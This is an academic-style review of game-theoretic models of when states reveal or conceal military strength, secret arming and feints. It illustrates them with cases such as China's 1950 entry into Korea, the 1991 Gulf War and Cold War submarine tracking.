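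Someone protecting a secret may also hide unrelated facts. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 1990 example by the economists Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, in which a firm withholds information that would have made the market more efficient if released, in order to protect a separate secret, a technology that gives it an advantage.

Even complete freedom to choose what to prove is sometimes not enough. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine a village at the foot of a mountain whose warriors have camped somewhere on the slopes. Warriors who camp higher up are tougher. In a fight, the village's rival will send paratroopers, who want to land near the camp. The village wants them to land far from its homes. The village may prove any true statement about the camp's position, but altitude determines both the warriors' strength and how close to the village the rival should land.

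When fighting costs each side 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the village proves its warriors' strength only if their chance of winning is above about 0.38. A weaker village stays silent to influence where the fighting happens, because a rival that does not know where the camp is will land higher up the mountain. The village stays silent in about 62% of the possible positions, and in all of them the two sides fight, although in some both would have been better off settling.

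The model also assumes that both countries know how likely country 1 thinks it is that country 2 is strong. This probability determines whether country 2's staying silent leads to war. As in Slantchev and Tarar's model, if the probability is above a threshold, here two-thirds, country 1 makes the generous offer to everyone, so a strong country 2 can have peace without revealing anything.

If country 2 does not know how pessimistic its rival is, it may stay silent and risk war. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that silence will lead to war, and otherwise expects the same settlement it would get by disclosing. Disclosure is then worth half as much as it would be if silence were certain to lead to war. Under an even split, the largest loss L that country 2 would accept in order to disclose therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.05. With a loss of 0.08, country 2 would disclose if it were sure that silence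 meant war, but here it stays silent, and war follows half the time.

Good spying by country 1 can make country 2 more willing to prove its strength, provided country 2 knows how much its rival has found out. With the payoffs used here, country 1 attacks if it is more than 60% sure where the weak point is, so even an imperfect clue can be dangerous. But if its spies have already made it 80% sure, it will attack with or without an inspection, and country 2 already expects to lose 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. An inspection would add only 0.03 to that loss, well below the limit of 0.1 under an even split.

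Finally, the model allows a single offer and no later dealings. In a longer crisis, country 2 could show its strength by refusing offers at some risk of war, without revealing where its weak point is. Staying silent would then no longer make war certain. Country 2 might also have time to move or repair the weak point before the inspectors arrived, which would reduce L directly.

The prospect of later disputes could also restrain country 1. Under an even split, each settlement with a strong opponent is worth 0.1 more to country 1 than a war, and a sneak attack gains it the same amount. Suppose that after such an attack country 2 would never admit inspectors again, and every later dispute would end in war. Country 1 would then do better not to exploit the weak point if, at every stage, it expected more than one further dispute on average. In that case, country 2 could disclose without the binding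 promise that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose as a remedy, except in a dispute that would settle the rivalry for good, because country 1 would then have no future settlements to lose.

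## Hiding strength in order to fight better

An inspection can be dangerous even if it exposes no weak point, because a rival that learns its opponent is strong can call up reserves or spend more on the war. A strong side wants to look strong while it bargains, to get good terms, but if war comes it wants its rival to have thought it weak and prepared too little.

Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, modelled this conflict. The strong side in the model sometimes resolves it with a feint, which means deliberately imitating a weak side during the bargaining. (A bluff is the reverse, a weak side's imitation of a strong one.)

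### The demand and the decision to arm

In Slantchev's model, two players bargain over a divisible benefit. Both are risk-neutral, so the share that player 1 demands could equally be its settlement odds. Only player 1 knows whether it is strong or weak. It makes a single demand, and if player 2 accepts, they settle. If player 2 rejects the demand, it decides whether to pay for extra arms, and then they fight. Player 2 makes that decision after seeing the demand, so a demand that reveals strength also gives player 2 a reason to arm.

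Suppose a strong player 1 would win a war with probability 0.9 if player 2 did not arm and 0.6 if player 2 did. A weak player 1 would win with probability 0.3 and 0.25 in the same two cases. Arming reduces player 2's payoff by 0.1, and fighting reduces each player's payoff by 0.05. Player 2 initially thinks player 1 is equally likely to be strong or weak.

Arming improves player 2's chances by 0.3 against a strong opponent, which is worth the cost, and by only 0.05 against a weak one, which is not. Let q be the probability, in player 2's view after it has seen the demand, that its opponent is strong. Player 2 arms when 0.3q + 0.05(1 − q) is more than 0.1, which means when q is above 0.2. In general, if arming costs k and improves player 2's chances by bs against a strong opponent and bw against a weak one, the threshold is

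q* = (k − bw) / (bs − bw).

If player 2 believes the probability that player 1 is strong is exactly 0.2, it expects 0.53 from fighting whether or not it arms, so it will concede up to 0.47. If it is sure that player 1 is strong, it will arm and expect only 0.25 from fighting, so it will concede up to 0.75. If it is sure that player 1 is weak, it will concede no more than 0.35.

### How often the strong side pretends

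In equilibrium, a weak player 1 always demands 0.47. A strong one demands 0.75 three-quarters of the time and feints with a demand of 0.47 the rest of the time. Out of 1,000 crises, 500 weak players and 125 strong ones make the low demand. One in five of those who make it is therefore strong, which is just few enough for player 2 not to arm. If strong players feinted more often, the low demand would become suspicious and the feint would stop working. With q0 for player 2's initial belief, the probability of a feint is

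f = q*(1 − q0) / (q0(1 − q*)),

which comes to 0.25 here.

A strong player 1 will mix its demands in this way only if both are worth the same to it. In one equilibrium, player 2 rejects the low demand with probability 0.25 and the high one with probability 0.925. After deducting the cost of fighting, a war is worth 0.85 to a strong player 1 if player 2 has not armed and 0.55 if it has. The two demands are then worth

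low: 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.47 = 0.565

high: 0.925 × 0.55 + 0.075 × 0.75 = 0.565.

A weak player 1 has no incentive to bluff, because the low demand is worth about 0.42 to it and the high demand only 0.24.

A strong player that feints makes a low demand in the hope that player 2 will reject it and fight unprepared. Without that chance the demand would make no sense, because a settlement of 0.47 is worse for the strong player than a war against an armed opponent. Slantchev describes such a feint as an attempt to lure the opponent into war. With other numbers, the low settlement is better than war against an armed opponent, and a feint can work even if player 2 always accepts.

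Player 2's rejection rates can vary somewhat. With these numbers, it can reject the low demand with any probability from about 0.21 to 0.39, as long as it adjusts its response to the high demand to match. (Slantchev's formula would allow up to 0.55, but above 0.39 a weak player 1 would switch to the high demand.)

This version of the game has no equilibrium in which the strong and the weak always make different demands, although some versions do. A weak player 1 that revealed its weakness would get only 0.35 and would be tempted to ask for a little more. Player 2 would have to refuse such requests often to discourage them. A strong player 1 would then make the same request, because it would welcome a refusal from an opponent that thought it was weak and did not arm.

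After a feint has led to war, player 1 knows that its chance of winning is 0.9, while player 2 puts its own chance at 0.58. These add up to 1.48, and when fighting costs each side 0.05, the players cannot settle if the sum is above 1.1. But feints account for only about 6% of the wars in this example. Most wars follow the high demand, when both players know that player 1 is strong. Player 2 has to reject that demand most of the time, or else weak players would make it too.

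Slantchev also studied a version in which both sides choose how much effort to put into the war. In this version, a strong player always expects a worse result as its opponent becomes surer that it is strong. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2008), a set of slides on an earlier form of this version, gives an example in which neither player is sure how strong the other is. War is worth 0.31 to a strong player 1 if it has feigned weakness and 0.20 if its demand has revealed its strength. It feigns weakness 30% of the time.

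### Why a more valuable deception can be rarer

In Slantchev's model, strong players feint less often when surprise gives them a larger advantage. Suppose a strong player 1's chance of winning against an unarmed opponent rises from 0.9 to 0.95, while its chance against an armed one stays at 0.6. Player 2 now has more to lose by being caught unprepared, so it arms whenever it thinks there is more than a 17% chance that its opponent is strong. A strong player 1 must then feint less often so that the low demand does not arouse suspicion, and the probability that it feints falls from 25% to 20%. The low demand also falls slightly, from 0.47 to 0.46.

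For the same reason, a strong player feints more often if it would also do well against a prepared opponent. If its chance of beating an armed player 2 rises from 0.6 to 0.7, player 2 gains less from arming. Player 2 then arms only when it believes the chance that its opponent is strong is above one-third, so the strong player can feint half the time.

Feints also weaken a safeguard against war. An enemy's confidence should make a rational leader doubt their own chances of winning, but a leader who has worked to make the enemy overconfident cannot draw that conclusion, because the feint may have caused the confidence. Slantchev adds that democracies may be at a disadvantage in a crisis. Many scholars think open debate makes a democracy's threats more believable, but a rival that believes a threat can also prepare for war. This is an inference from the model, and the paper does not test it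 on data.

### China's entry into the Korean War

Slantchev's main example is China's intervention in Korea in 1950. In late September, United Nations forces, most of them American and South Korean, had broken the North Korean army. They then had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel, the former border, or go on and unify the country. On 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would send troops if American forces crossed the line. According to *The Big Question*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history of the war, Zhou added that China would not do so if only South Koreans crossed.

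American officials doubted the warning, and General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence staff in Tokyo judged it to be probable "diplomatic blackmail". American troops crossed the parallel on about 9 October, and the first Chinese units crossed the Yalu River into North Korea a few days later. On 15 October MacArthur told President Truman that there was very little chance of intervention and that China could get no more than 60,000 men across the river, but about 120,000 had already crossed or were on their way.

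The American estimates rose slowly. On 8 November the CIA's *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950) put Chinese strength in North Korea at 30,000 to 40,000. On 24 November, when MacArthur launched an offensive meant to finish the war, the Tokyo command estimated about 45,000 to 70,000. About 300,000 Chinese soldiers were waiting, and they attacked within days. Over the next two months the UN forces retreated some 200 miles and lost Seoul for the second time in the war.

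The Chinese army hid its troops well by marching at night, lying camouflaged by day, and using code names that made whole armies look like small detachments. It attacked in late October, fought for about two weeks, and then broke off. Cohen (1988), in *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*, quotes the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, who later explained that his troops broke off as a way of "purposely showing ourselves to be weak" to make the enemy arrogant and draw it deep into their territory.

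The strategist Thomas Schelling thought that China might have persuaded the UN forces to stop near Pyongyang if it had entered early and conspicuously, and he found its secrecy hard to explain. Slantchev argues that revealing the army would have weakened China's position if the UN forces had advanced anyway. American aircraft might have destroyed the Chinese columns before they could fight, and the United States might have put more effort into the war. China instead made the moderate demand that the Americans stay south of the parallel, and kept the advantage of surprise in case they refused.

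Historians disagree about what China wanted, and Slantchev's explanation depends on the answer. Kim (2016), in *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited*, reviews the main accounts. Allen Whiting saw a reluctant response to a threat on China's border. Chen Jian emphasized the Communist Party's revolutionary aims, while Shen Zhihua emphasized the hope of Soviet security guarantees and economic aid. If Mao wanted a war for such reasons, he gave up no deal by hiding his troops. Slantchev finds it highly doubtful that China preferred fighting to using deterrence to prevent unification. *An Eye for an Eye*, a study of the signals the two sides sent, describes Beijing as shifting from deterrence to preemption, in which case secrecy may have meant different things at different times.

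The dates also weaken the case for a feint in early October. Kim reports that Mao told the Soviet Union on 3 and 12 October that China would not send troops, and that the party leadership reversed this on 13 October. A government may fail to send a costly signal simply because it has not decided to fight. The Americans had already crossed the parallel by the time China decided.

Kim thinks Chinese leaders expected the UN forces to halt on a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan once China had sent troops, which would have given China northern Korea without a fight. That plan could work only if the enemy noticed the troops, so it does not fit well with how thoroughly China hid them.

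American errors had other causes too. Cohen shows that MacArthur's staff tracked the Chinese build-up in Manchuria fairly accurately, and by early November put it at more than 400,000 men. But they expected the methods that had broken the North Koreans to break or cripple the Chinese too, even though they knew that air attacks on supply lines would hurt Chinese divisions less. The Chinese army fought differently, relying on infiltration and night assaults. The Americans would therefore have underestimated the Chinese even with an accurate count of their soldiers in Korea.

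Korea is therefore good evidence that an army can gain a great deal when its enemy thinks it weak, but weaker evidence that China passed up a settlement to get that advantage. Peng was describing a battlefield lure after the fighting had started, and Slantchev accepts that the war may have been unavoidable by November.

### What cheap proof would change

Slantchev's players cannot prove their strength. If a strong player 1 in the example could prove it at no cost, it would demand 0.75 and player 2 would accept. In the feint equilibrium, it gets only 0.565. Even if the two players split the savings from peace evenly, a strong player 1 that could prove its strength would get 0.65.

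This does not contradict the earlier rule about countermeasures, even though proof would cut player 1's chance of winning by 0.3 and a settlement saves only 0.2. That rule assumed that a silent side would certainly fight an unprepared rival. In Slantchev's game, player 1 cannot count on that, because player 2 accepts the low demand three times out of four and arms before fighting over the high one.

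In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey (2015) makes this criticism and notes that soldiers have often found easy ways to prove their strength. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a large Confederate army surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, would not take the Confederates' word for their numbers and asked to see their forces. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered.

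Lindsey argues that states may keep their secrets and fight even when they could easily prove their strength, because the outcome of a war depends on how each side uses its forces as well as on how many it has. An enemy that does not know the plan of attack may defend the wrong place. Weak states can also benefit if the enemy diverts troops to meet a threat that does not exist.

### Two ways to attack

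In Lindsey's model, the side with the secret, here called the attacker, can use a direct approach, whose chances of success both sides know, or an indirect one, whose chances only the attacker knows. If they fight, the other side, the defender, has to choose which approach to prepare for without knowing which one the attacker will use.

Before any fighting, the defender may make an offer. The attacker can accept it, prove its type at no cost, or fight. If it proves its type, the two sides settle and evenly split the savings from avoiding war. Because both have the same costs of war, the attacker's settlement odds then equal its chance of winning a war in which the defender knew its type.

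Lindsey gives formulas and no numbers. The table shows one set of chances that fits them.

| Attacker's type | Direct approach (unexpected / expected) | Indirect approach (unexpected / expected) | Settlement odds after proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Weak | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.2 |

A strong attacker never does worse with the indirect approach, and does much better with it if the defender has prepared for the direct one. A defender that knew the attacker was strong would therefore prepare for the indirect approach and hold the attacker's chance of success to 0.4. A defender that knew the attacker was weak would prepare for the direct approach. Only an attacker of middling strength could still surprise a defender that knew its strength, because that attacker would be equally willing to use either approach.

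Now suppose war costs each side 0.08, and the defender thinks the attacker has a 5% chance of being strong, 45% of being middling and 50% of being weak. In equilibrium the defender makes no serious offer and, if war comes, prepares for the direct approach 60% of the time. A strong attacker wins with probability 0.64, so fighting is worth 0.56 to it after costs. Proving its strength would bring only 0.4, so it always fights.

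A weak attacker wins with probability 0.28, because the defender sometimes prepares for an indirect attack that a weak attacker would never make. After costs, fighting is worth 0.2 to the weak attacker, the same as admitting its weakness. It fights one time in five. The middle type always proves its strength, because its settlement odds already reflect its ability to surprise the defender. The overall risk of war is 15%, and the attacker is weak in two-thirds of the wars.

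The defender could prevent all these wars by offering 0.28. Weak attackers would accept, so any attacker that still chose to fight would reveal that it was strong. A strong attacker would therefore do better to prove its strength and settle. But most weak attackers settle for 0.2, so the defender does slightly better on average by offering that and risking war. If it thought the chance of a strong attacker was slightly higher, say 7%, it would offer 0.28.

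Fey and Ramsay's doubts about mutual optimism rest on treating an enemy's readiness to fight as a sign that the enemy is strong, but in Lindsey's model this sign is much less clear. In this example, a defender that sees its opponent choose war should still think the opponent is twice as likely to be weak as strong.

### The Gulf War and Minorca

Lindsey uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of an underestimated opponent. Iraq knew roughly how many American troops it faced, and both sides expected a direct assault on occupied Kuwait to cause about 10,000 American casualties, which American leaders considered too many. The Americans instead planned a flanking attack through the desert to the west, expecting 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. Iraq put its best forces in Kuwait and gave the desert route almost no thought.

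The United States could easily have shown Iraq that the attack was possible. Civilian shops sold the satellite navigation receivers that made it practical, and Iraq could have driven a few vehicles across the desert to test the ground. But a warning would have let Iraq move its defences. Lindsey cites no American official who considered showing Iraq the plan to get a settlement, so the case fits the model but does not confirm that officials made such a choice. The atomic bomb is a better example of a deliberate choice. American officials considered demonstrating it to Japan in 1945 and rejected the idea, partly because Japan might then have moved prisoners of war near the likely targets or concentrated its fighters against the bombers.

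In 1756, Britain made the opposite mistake and overestimated its opponent, which helped France. British leaders feared an invasion across the English Channel. France had no troop transports in the Channel ports and had dropped any such plan by January, but it kept up the appearance of preparing. Britain kept an unnecessarily strong fleet at home and sent only a small squadron to the Mediterranean, where the French took the island of Minorca. Lindsey finds no sign that Britain's exaggerated fears made it more willing to compromise. The two countries were already fighting in North America, so deception can more easily explain where France attacked than why they were at war.

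### How the two explanations compare

In Slantchev's model, a strong side hides its strength so that its enemy will make too little effort. In Lindsey's model, both strong and weak attackers keep secrets so that the enemy will prepare for the wrong attack. This second kind of secret seems to be more common. Lindsey cites Barton Whaley's survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968, in which nearly three-quarters of the surprises concerned the place or direction of the attack.

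Lindsey also argues that secret mobilization is a poor reason to stay silent for long. Once its troops are ready, a state that can prove their readiness might as well reveal them and take a good settlement. The rival might agree, then arm and demand better terms. But then the obstacle to settlement would be that the rival could not be trusted to keep its promises, which Powell treats as a separate cause of war.

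In both models, a bigger advantage from surprise can make the rival more careful. Slantchev's player 2 arms on less suspicion, and Lindsey's defender becomes more willing to make the offer that prevents war. When surprise is worth very little, Lindsey's attacker has no reason to hide its type and proves it. War is therefore most likely when surprise is worth a moderate amount.

Proving strength without revealing a plan would solve the weak-point problem, but it would not help Lindsey's strong attacker. In the example, only an attacker whose best approach is indirect has settlement odds of 0.4, and only one whose best approach is direct has odds of 0.2, so a defender that learned just the odds could work out which attack to prepare for.

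## Secret arming and the uncertainty it creates

Slantchev's strong player and Lindsey's strong attacker both enter the crisis with a secret, but neither model explains its origin. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, trace such secrets to the decision to arm. In their models, two states begin with no private information, invest in their forces, and then bargain, going to war if they fail to agree. The states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about how strong they have become, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori think this explains why states spend so much on military secrecy and why they often disagree about the balance of forces.

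### Why known arms and certain peace cannot go together

The reasoning is easiest to follow when only one side can arm, as in a model from *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019). The offers in this model are shares of a prize, but the results carry over to settlement odds because both sides are risk-neutral.

In this version of the earlier two-country example, country 2 starts out weak and can pay 0.1 to arm, and country 1 cannot see whether it has. The other numbers are unchanged, so war is worth 0.6 to an armed country 2 and 0.2 to an unarmed one. Country 1 again makes a single offer.

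If country 1 were sure that country 2 had not armed, it would offer 0.2. Country 2 could then do better by arming in secret, refusing the offer and fighting, which would leave it with 0.5 after paying for the arms. If country 1 were sure that country 2 had armed, it would offer 0.6 and there would be no war. But country 2 could then get the same 0.6 without arming and save the 0.1 that arms cost. Since country 2 would gain by defying either expectation, in equilibrium country 1 cannot be sure whether country 2 has armed.

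Instead, country 2 arms with probability two-thirds. That is the threshold from the earlier examples, at which country 1 is indifferent between the generous offer and the low one. Country 1 makes the low offer a quarter of the time, which gives an unarmed country 2

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5

on average, exactly what an armed one gets after paying for its arms. War follows when an armed country 2 receives the low offer, which happens one time in six.

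The probability can describe a government's behaviour even if the government does not choose at random. Meirowitz and colleagues point out that it can also represent how much country 2 invests in a technology that may or may not work. Game theorists also know that small private differences in what governments want can make their choices look random to their rivals.

### Open arming and preventive war

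If country 1 could see the arms, the risk of war in this example would disappear, but country 2 would arm every time. It would spend 0.1 on arms and get 0.6, compared with 0.2 if it stayed weak. Together the two countries would lose 0.1, all of it on arms. This equals their average loss under secrecy, which comes partly from arms and partly from war.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) reaches a different conclusion about open arming because its model allows a state to attack before its rival's new weapons are ready. If a large military investment would be visible, the threat of such a preventive war deters it, and peace prevails. If the investment might go undetected, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and finish before its rival can attack. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone.

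A simple game, much cruder than theirs, shows how this works. Suppose country 2 can spend 0.3 on a weapons programme that, if completed, shifts 0.4 of the prize to it from country 1. Country 1 can strike first, which lowers its own payoff by 0.1 and destroys any programme that exists. Any other damage the strike does to country 2 is the same whether or not it has a programme. If country 1 can see the programme, it will strike, so country 2 never starts one.

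If country 1 cannot see whether country 2 has a programme, a strike is worthwhile only when the chance of a programme is at least one in four. Country 2 will start a programme only when the chance of a strike is no more than one in four. In equilibrium, country 2 starts a programme a quarter of the time and country 1 strikes a quarter of the time, so three-quarters of strikes hit a country that has no programme. If country 1 lost only 0.05 by striking, country 2 would start a programme one time in eight, and seven-eighths of strikes would be mistaken.

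In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro likewise states that, in the full model, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that is not arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their argument with the 2003 American-led invasion of Iraq.

In some models, war can occur even when countries can see each other's arms. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models countries that choose their arms, see each other's choices, and then decide whether to fight. Unless the costs of war are very high or very low, there is some chance of war in every period.

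### A lottery whose odds follow strength

A settlement lottery whose odds follow proven strength also rewards building strength. Suppose two equal countries can each arm openly at a cost of 0.15 of the prize's value, neither can strike first, and an armed country would beat an unarmed one with probability 0.7. If the lottery's odds match the win probabilities, arming raises a country's chance of the prize from 0.5 to 0.7 when its rival is unarmed, and from 0.3 to 0.5 when its rival is armed. The gain of 0.2 exceeds the cost in either case, so both arm. Each then has an even chance of the prize, worth 0.35 after the cost of arms, compared with 0.5 if neither had armed.

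Different odds could prevent this. When only one country is armed and fighting costs each side 0.1, the acceptable range for the armed country's odds is again 0.6 to 0.8. If the rule gives it 0.6, arming raises a country's chance of winning the lottery by only 0.1, which is less than the cost of the arms, so neither country arms. But the armed country then gets no more from the lottery than from a war. As with the earlier disclosure rule, a strong side in that position will not prove its strength if doing so exposes even a minor weakness. Giving the strong side better odds encourages it to disclose its strength but also encourages countries to arm.

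Even if the odds are fixed before anyone arms, a country could still build up its forces in secret, refuse the draw and fight, unless something binds it to take part. Where preventive war is possible, a rule that sets the odds by proven strength may make suspicion more dangerous. A country that finishes a secret programme can then prove its new strength and get better odds without fighting, which gives a rival that suspects the programme more reason to strike early.

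### How peace talks can increase arming

The prospect of a costly war discourages some states from arming. Anything that makes war less likely once a dispute has begun weakens that restraint. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) find that direct peace talks can weaken it so much that war becomes more common overall.

In their model, two countries secretly decide whether to arm and then each demand a share of the prize. If the demands total more than the whole prize, the countries fight. With the win probabilities and war costs used above, and arms that cost 0.06, each country arms 40% of the time. Armed countries demand 0.6 and unarmed ones 0.4, so they fight only when both are armed, which happens 16% of the time.

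An armed country thus has a 40% chance of ending up in a war, which keeps more countries from arming. Now suppose the two countries can talk before making their demands. An unarmed country has reason to be honest, because falsely claiming to be armed could lead to war with an armed opponent. If the talks allow one in ten pairs of armed countries to agree on an even split, arming becomes safer, so more countries arm until an armed country's chance of war is back at 40%. That happens when about 44% of countries arm, and the overall risk of war rises to about 18%.

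A mediator who hears from each country in confidence has the opposite effect. With the same numbers and the best possible mediator, countries arm 36% of the time and go to war 11% of the time. Such a mediator gives armed countries no more than they could get by fighting and gives unarmed countries more than they would get in direct talks, so countries gain less from arming. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that even a mediator told to discourage arming could do no better without outside money or independent information. But the mediator must be able to walk away and let some disputes end in war.

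They prove these comparisons for intermediate arms costs, between 0.05 and about 0.067 in this example, so the finding that talks increase war should not be read as a general rule. The concern applies more broadly, since a settlement procedure can look successful in the disputes it handles and still lead countries to enter more dangerous ones.

### What outside help does to arming

The paper on third-party intervention examines what happens when both sides expect outsiders to intervene. In the paper, "the challenger" is the side that can arm, which could be a state or a rebel group. The table gives the paper's results for the model with one hidden decision to arm.

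| Expected intervention | Arming by the challenger | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Help that makes only an armed challenger likelier to win | Rises | Falls |
| Help that makes only an unarmed challenger likelier to win | Falls | Rises |
| Relief that reduces the damage of every war | Rises | Rises |
| Relief only after wars with armed challengers | Rises | Rises |
| Relief only after wars with unarmed challengers | Falls | Rises |
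| Measures that make arms more expensive | No change | Rises, until arms cost too much to be worth buying |

(The paper's discussion of humanitarian aid says at one point that relief aimed at the most destructive wars would make war less likely. Its own formula implies the reverse.)

Changes that make a challenger more likely to arm often make war less likely, because the opponent adjusts its settlement offers. Military advisers who are useful only to a well-armed force make arming more attractive, but they also make low offers riskier, so the opponent makes fewer low offers. Help for an unarmed challenger reduces arming and encourages low offers.

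Making arms more expensive can make war more likely. In the example with country 1 and country 2, doubling the cost of arms from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves the probability of arming at two-thirds and doubles the risk of war to one in three. When arms cost more, country 1 can make the low offer more often before country 2 finds it worthwhile to arm every time. But if arms cost more than 0.4, country 2 never arms and there is no war. A partly effective embargo could therefore be worse than none, and Meirowitz and colleagues suggest that discounted American arms sales to Taiwan could make peace more likely.

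These results depend on each side being exactly indifferent between its options, so that any change in one side's costs changes the other side's behaviour. Governments may not adjust so precisely. Meirowitz and colleagues find the same pattern when the challenger can choose any level of arms. They prove this for the simplest case and give numerical examples for others, but do not test it against historical data.

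The paper also considers inspectors who sometimes discover whether the challenger, country 2, has armed and announce it publicly. In the example, a 10% chance of discovery cuts the risk of war from 17% to 10%, while country 2 still arms with probability two-thirds. At 25%, the risk of war reaches zero. The paper says the probability of arming stays the same for any chance of discovery short of certainty, but that cannot be right above 25%, because an unarmed country 2 would then face the low offer so often that it would do better to arm every time. Country 1 gains most from inspections that succeed just under 25% of the time, because they prevent nearly all wars without making country 2 certain to arm.

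### Choosing what to learn

A state can also create a secret by finding out how strong it is, through weapons tests or exercises whose results only its own officers may understand. Russia held its Zapad exercises in 1999 partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state's choice of whether to learn its own strength. In the model, one side makes the other a single offer. Neither side knows the receiver's strength at first, but the receiver can spend resources to learn it privately before the offer is made.

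Suppose country 2 would win a war with a probability between 0.35 and 0.65, with all values equally likely, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If country 2 does not know its strength, it expects a payoff of 0.4 from war, so country 1 offers 0.4 and country 2 accepts. An offer that country 2 is only just willing to accept gives it the most reason to investigate its strength, because it would want to refuse if it turned out to be stronger than average. At this offer, learning its strength is worth 0.0375 to country 2.

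The effect on war depends on how much learning costs:

- If it costs 0.01, country 2 always learns. Country 1 expects this and offers 0.45, and they fight one time in three.
- If it costs 0.03, country 2 learns 90% of the time. Country 1 offers only about 0.42, and they fight 40% of the time.
- If it costs 0.04, country 2 never learns, country 1 offers 0.4 and there is no war.

The risk of war is highest when the cost of learning is moderate, because the offer changes with that cost. At a cost of 0.03, Country 2 would not learn if it expected the generous offer of 0.45, and would certainly learn if it expected 0.4. The equilibrium offer lies between the two. As the cost rises, the offer falls, which raises the risk of war more than the drop in learning lowers it.

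This example also shows why evidence about uncertainty and war is hard to interpret. In it, war happens only when country 2 has learned its strength in private, yet the second case has less private information and more war than the first. Gibilisco and colleagues warn that such reversals can occur whenever states choose how much to learn. If states seek private information mainly in disputes where other conditions favour peace, it may be correlated with peace in the data even if it makes war more likely.

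Private information can also prevent war. When initial uncertainty is large compared with the costs of fighting, country 1 may make a low offer intended for an opponent that knows its own strength. An opponent that has learned nothing will refuse because it expects to do better by fighting, but one that has discovered it is weak will accept.

In the model, more initial uncertainty can reduce the overall risk of war, but only when much of that uncertainty is about the receiver's own costs of fighting. When it is entirely about who would win, more uncertainty never reduces the risk. Gibilisco and colleagues cite research by Tchaouchev (2025) that fits this result. In the fifteenth century, doubts about how well cannons worked fuelled conflict, and later battlefield demonstrations reduced conflict by bringing states' estimates of cannons' effectiveness closer together.

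## What states have revealed and concealed

Fifteenth-century cannons worked just as well after everyone watching a battle had seen what they could do, but some modern capabilities stop working once the enemy understands them. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, ask when a government would show such a capability to a rival, and test their answer on American efforts to track Soviet submarines during the Cold War.

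The historical record offers only indirect evidence about settlement lotteries, because its governments wanted to deter attacks or win a long arms competition, and none was setting odds for a prize. It also omits the best-kept secrets. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) gives the example of Tacit Blue, a stealthy American surveillance aircraft that flew 135 missions between 1982 and 1985 but that the United States did not acknowledge until 1996. Outsiders cannot count the programmes that governments still hide, or know how rivals would have behaved if they had learned of them.

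### When a secret is worth giving up

Green and Long call a capability clandestine if its value depends on a weakness that the rival could fix once it learned of the capability. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a method of finding submarines by their noise may fail once the enemy builds quieter ones. In an earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), they point out that a clandestine capability deters nobody while it stays secret, but demonstrating it lets the rival start work on a countermeasure.

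Most earlier writers thought that states had little reason to reveal secret military capabilities. Green and Long expect a state to reveal one more readily if it has other ways of doing the same job and if the rival would be slow to respond, for example by repairing the weakness that the capability exploits.

Both conditions affect L, the loss from disclosure in the earlier rule. Suppose a capability raises a state's win probability from 0.5 to 0.7. If nothing could replace it and the rival would certainly repair the weakness before a war, revealing it costs 0.2. If other capabilities would make up half the loss, and the rival has only a one-in-four chance of finishing the repair in time, L falls to

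0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.025.

The limit in the earlier example was 0.1, so the state would keep the capability secret in the first case and reveal it in the second.

Two episodes from the early 1980s illustrate the extremes of concealment and disclosure. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme, Canopy Wing, to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, and Washington did not signal the capability to them. In 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The ability to intercept such traffic was useful but hardly unique, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets. Green and Long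 infer the motives in both cases from how well the decisions fit their theory. The intercepts were also released to expose a lie, and they did little to show who would win a war.

The value of revealing a capability also depends on when a state does it. In an interview with International Security (2021), Long said that a state in a major war will simply use what it has. In a crisis, a state might reveal a capability to make its rival back down, but the rival could then fix the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. He therefore sees most of the value of disclosure in peacetime competition, where a state can lock in its political gains. A binding settlement lottery would also lock in a gain, because the loser could not reopen the dispute over the prize.

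### Tracking Soviet missile submarines

In the 1960s, Soviet submarines had to enter the Atlantic to threaten the United States because their nuclear missiles had such a short range. Most passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain on the way. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, an earlier article by Long and Green, explains how the US Navy found them. A network of underwater microphones used a deep layer of the ocean in which sound travels hundreds of miles with little loss of clarity. This gave a rough position, and aircraft and quiet American submarines then searched the area. An American submarine could sometimes follow its target for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the submarines they were following.

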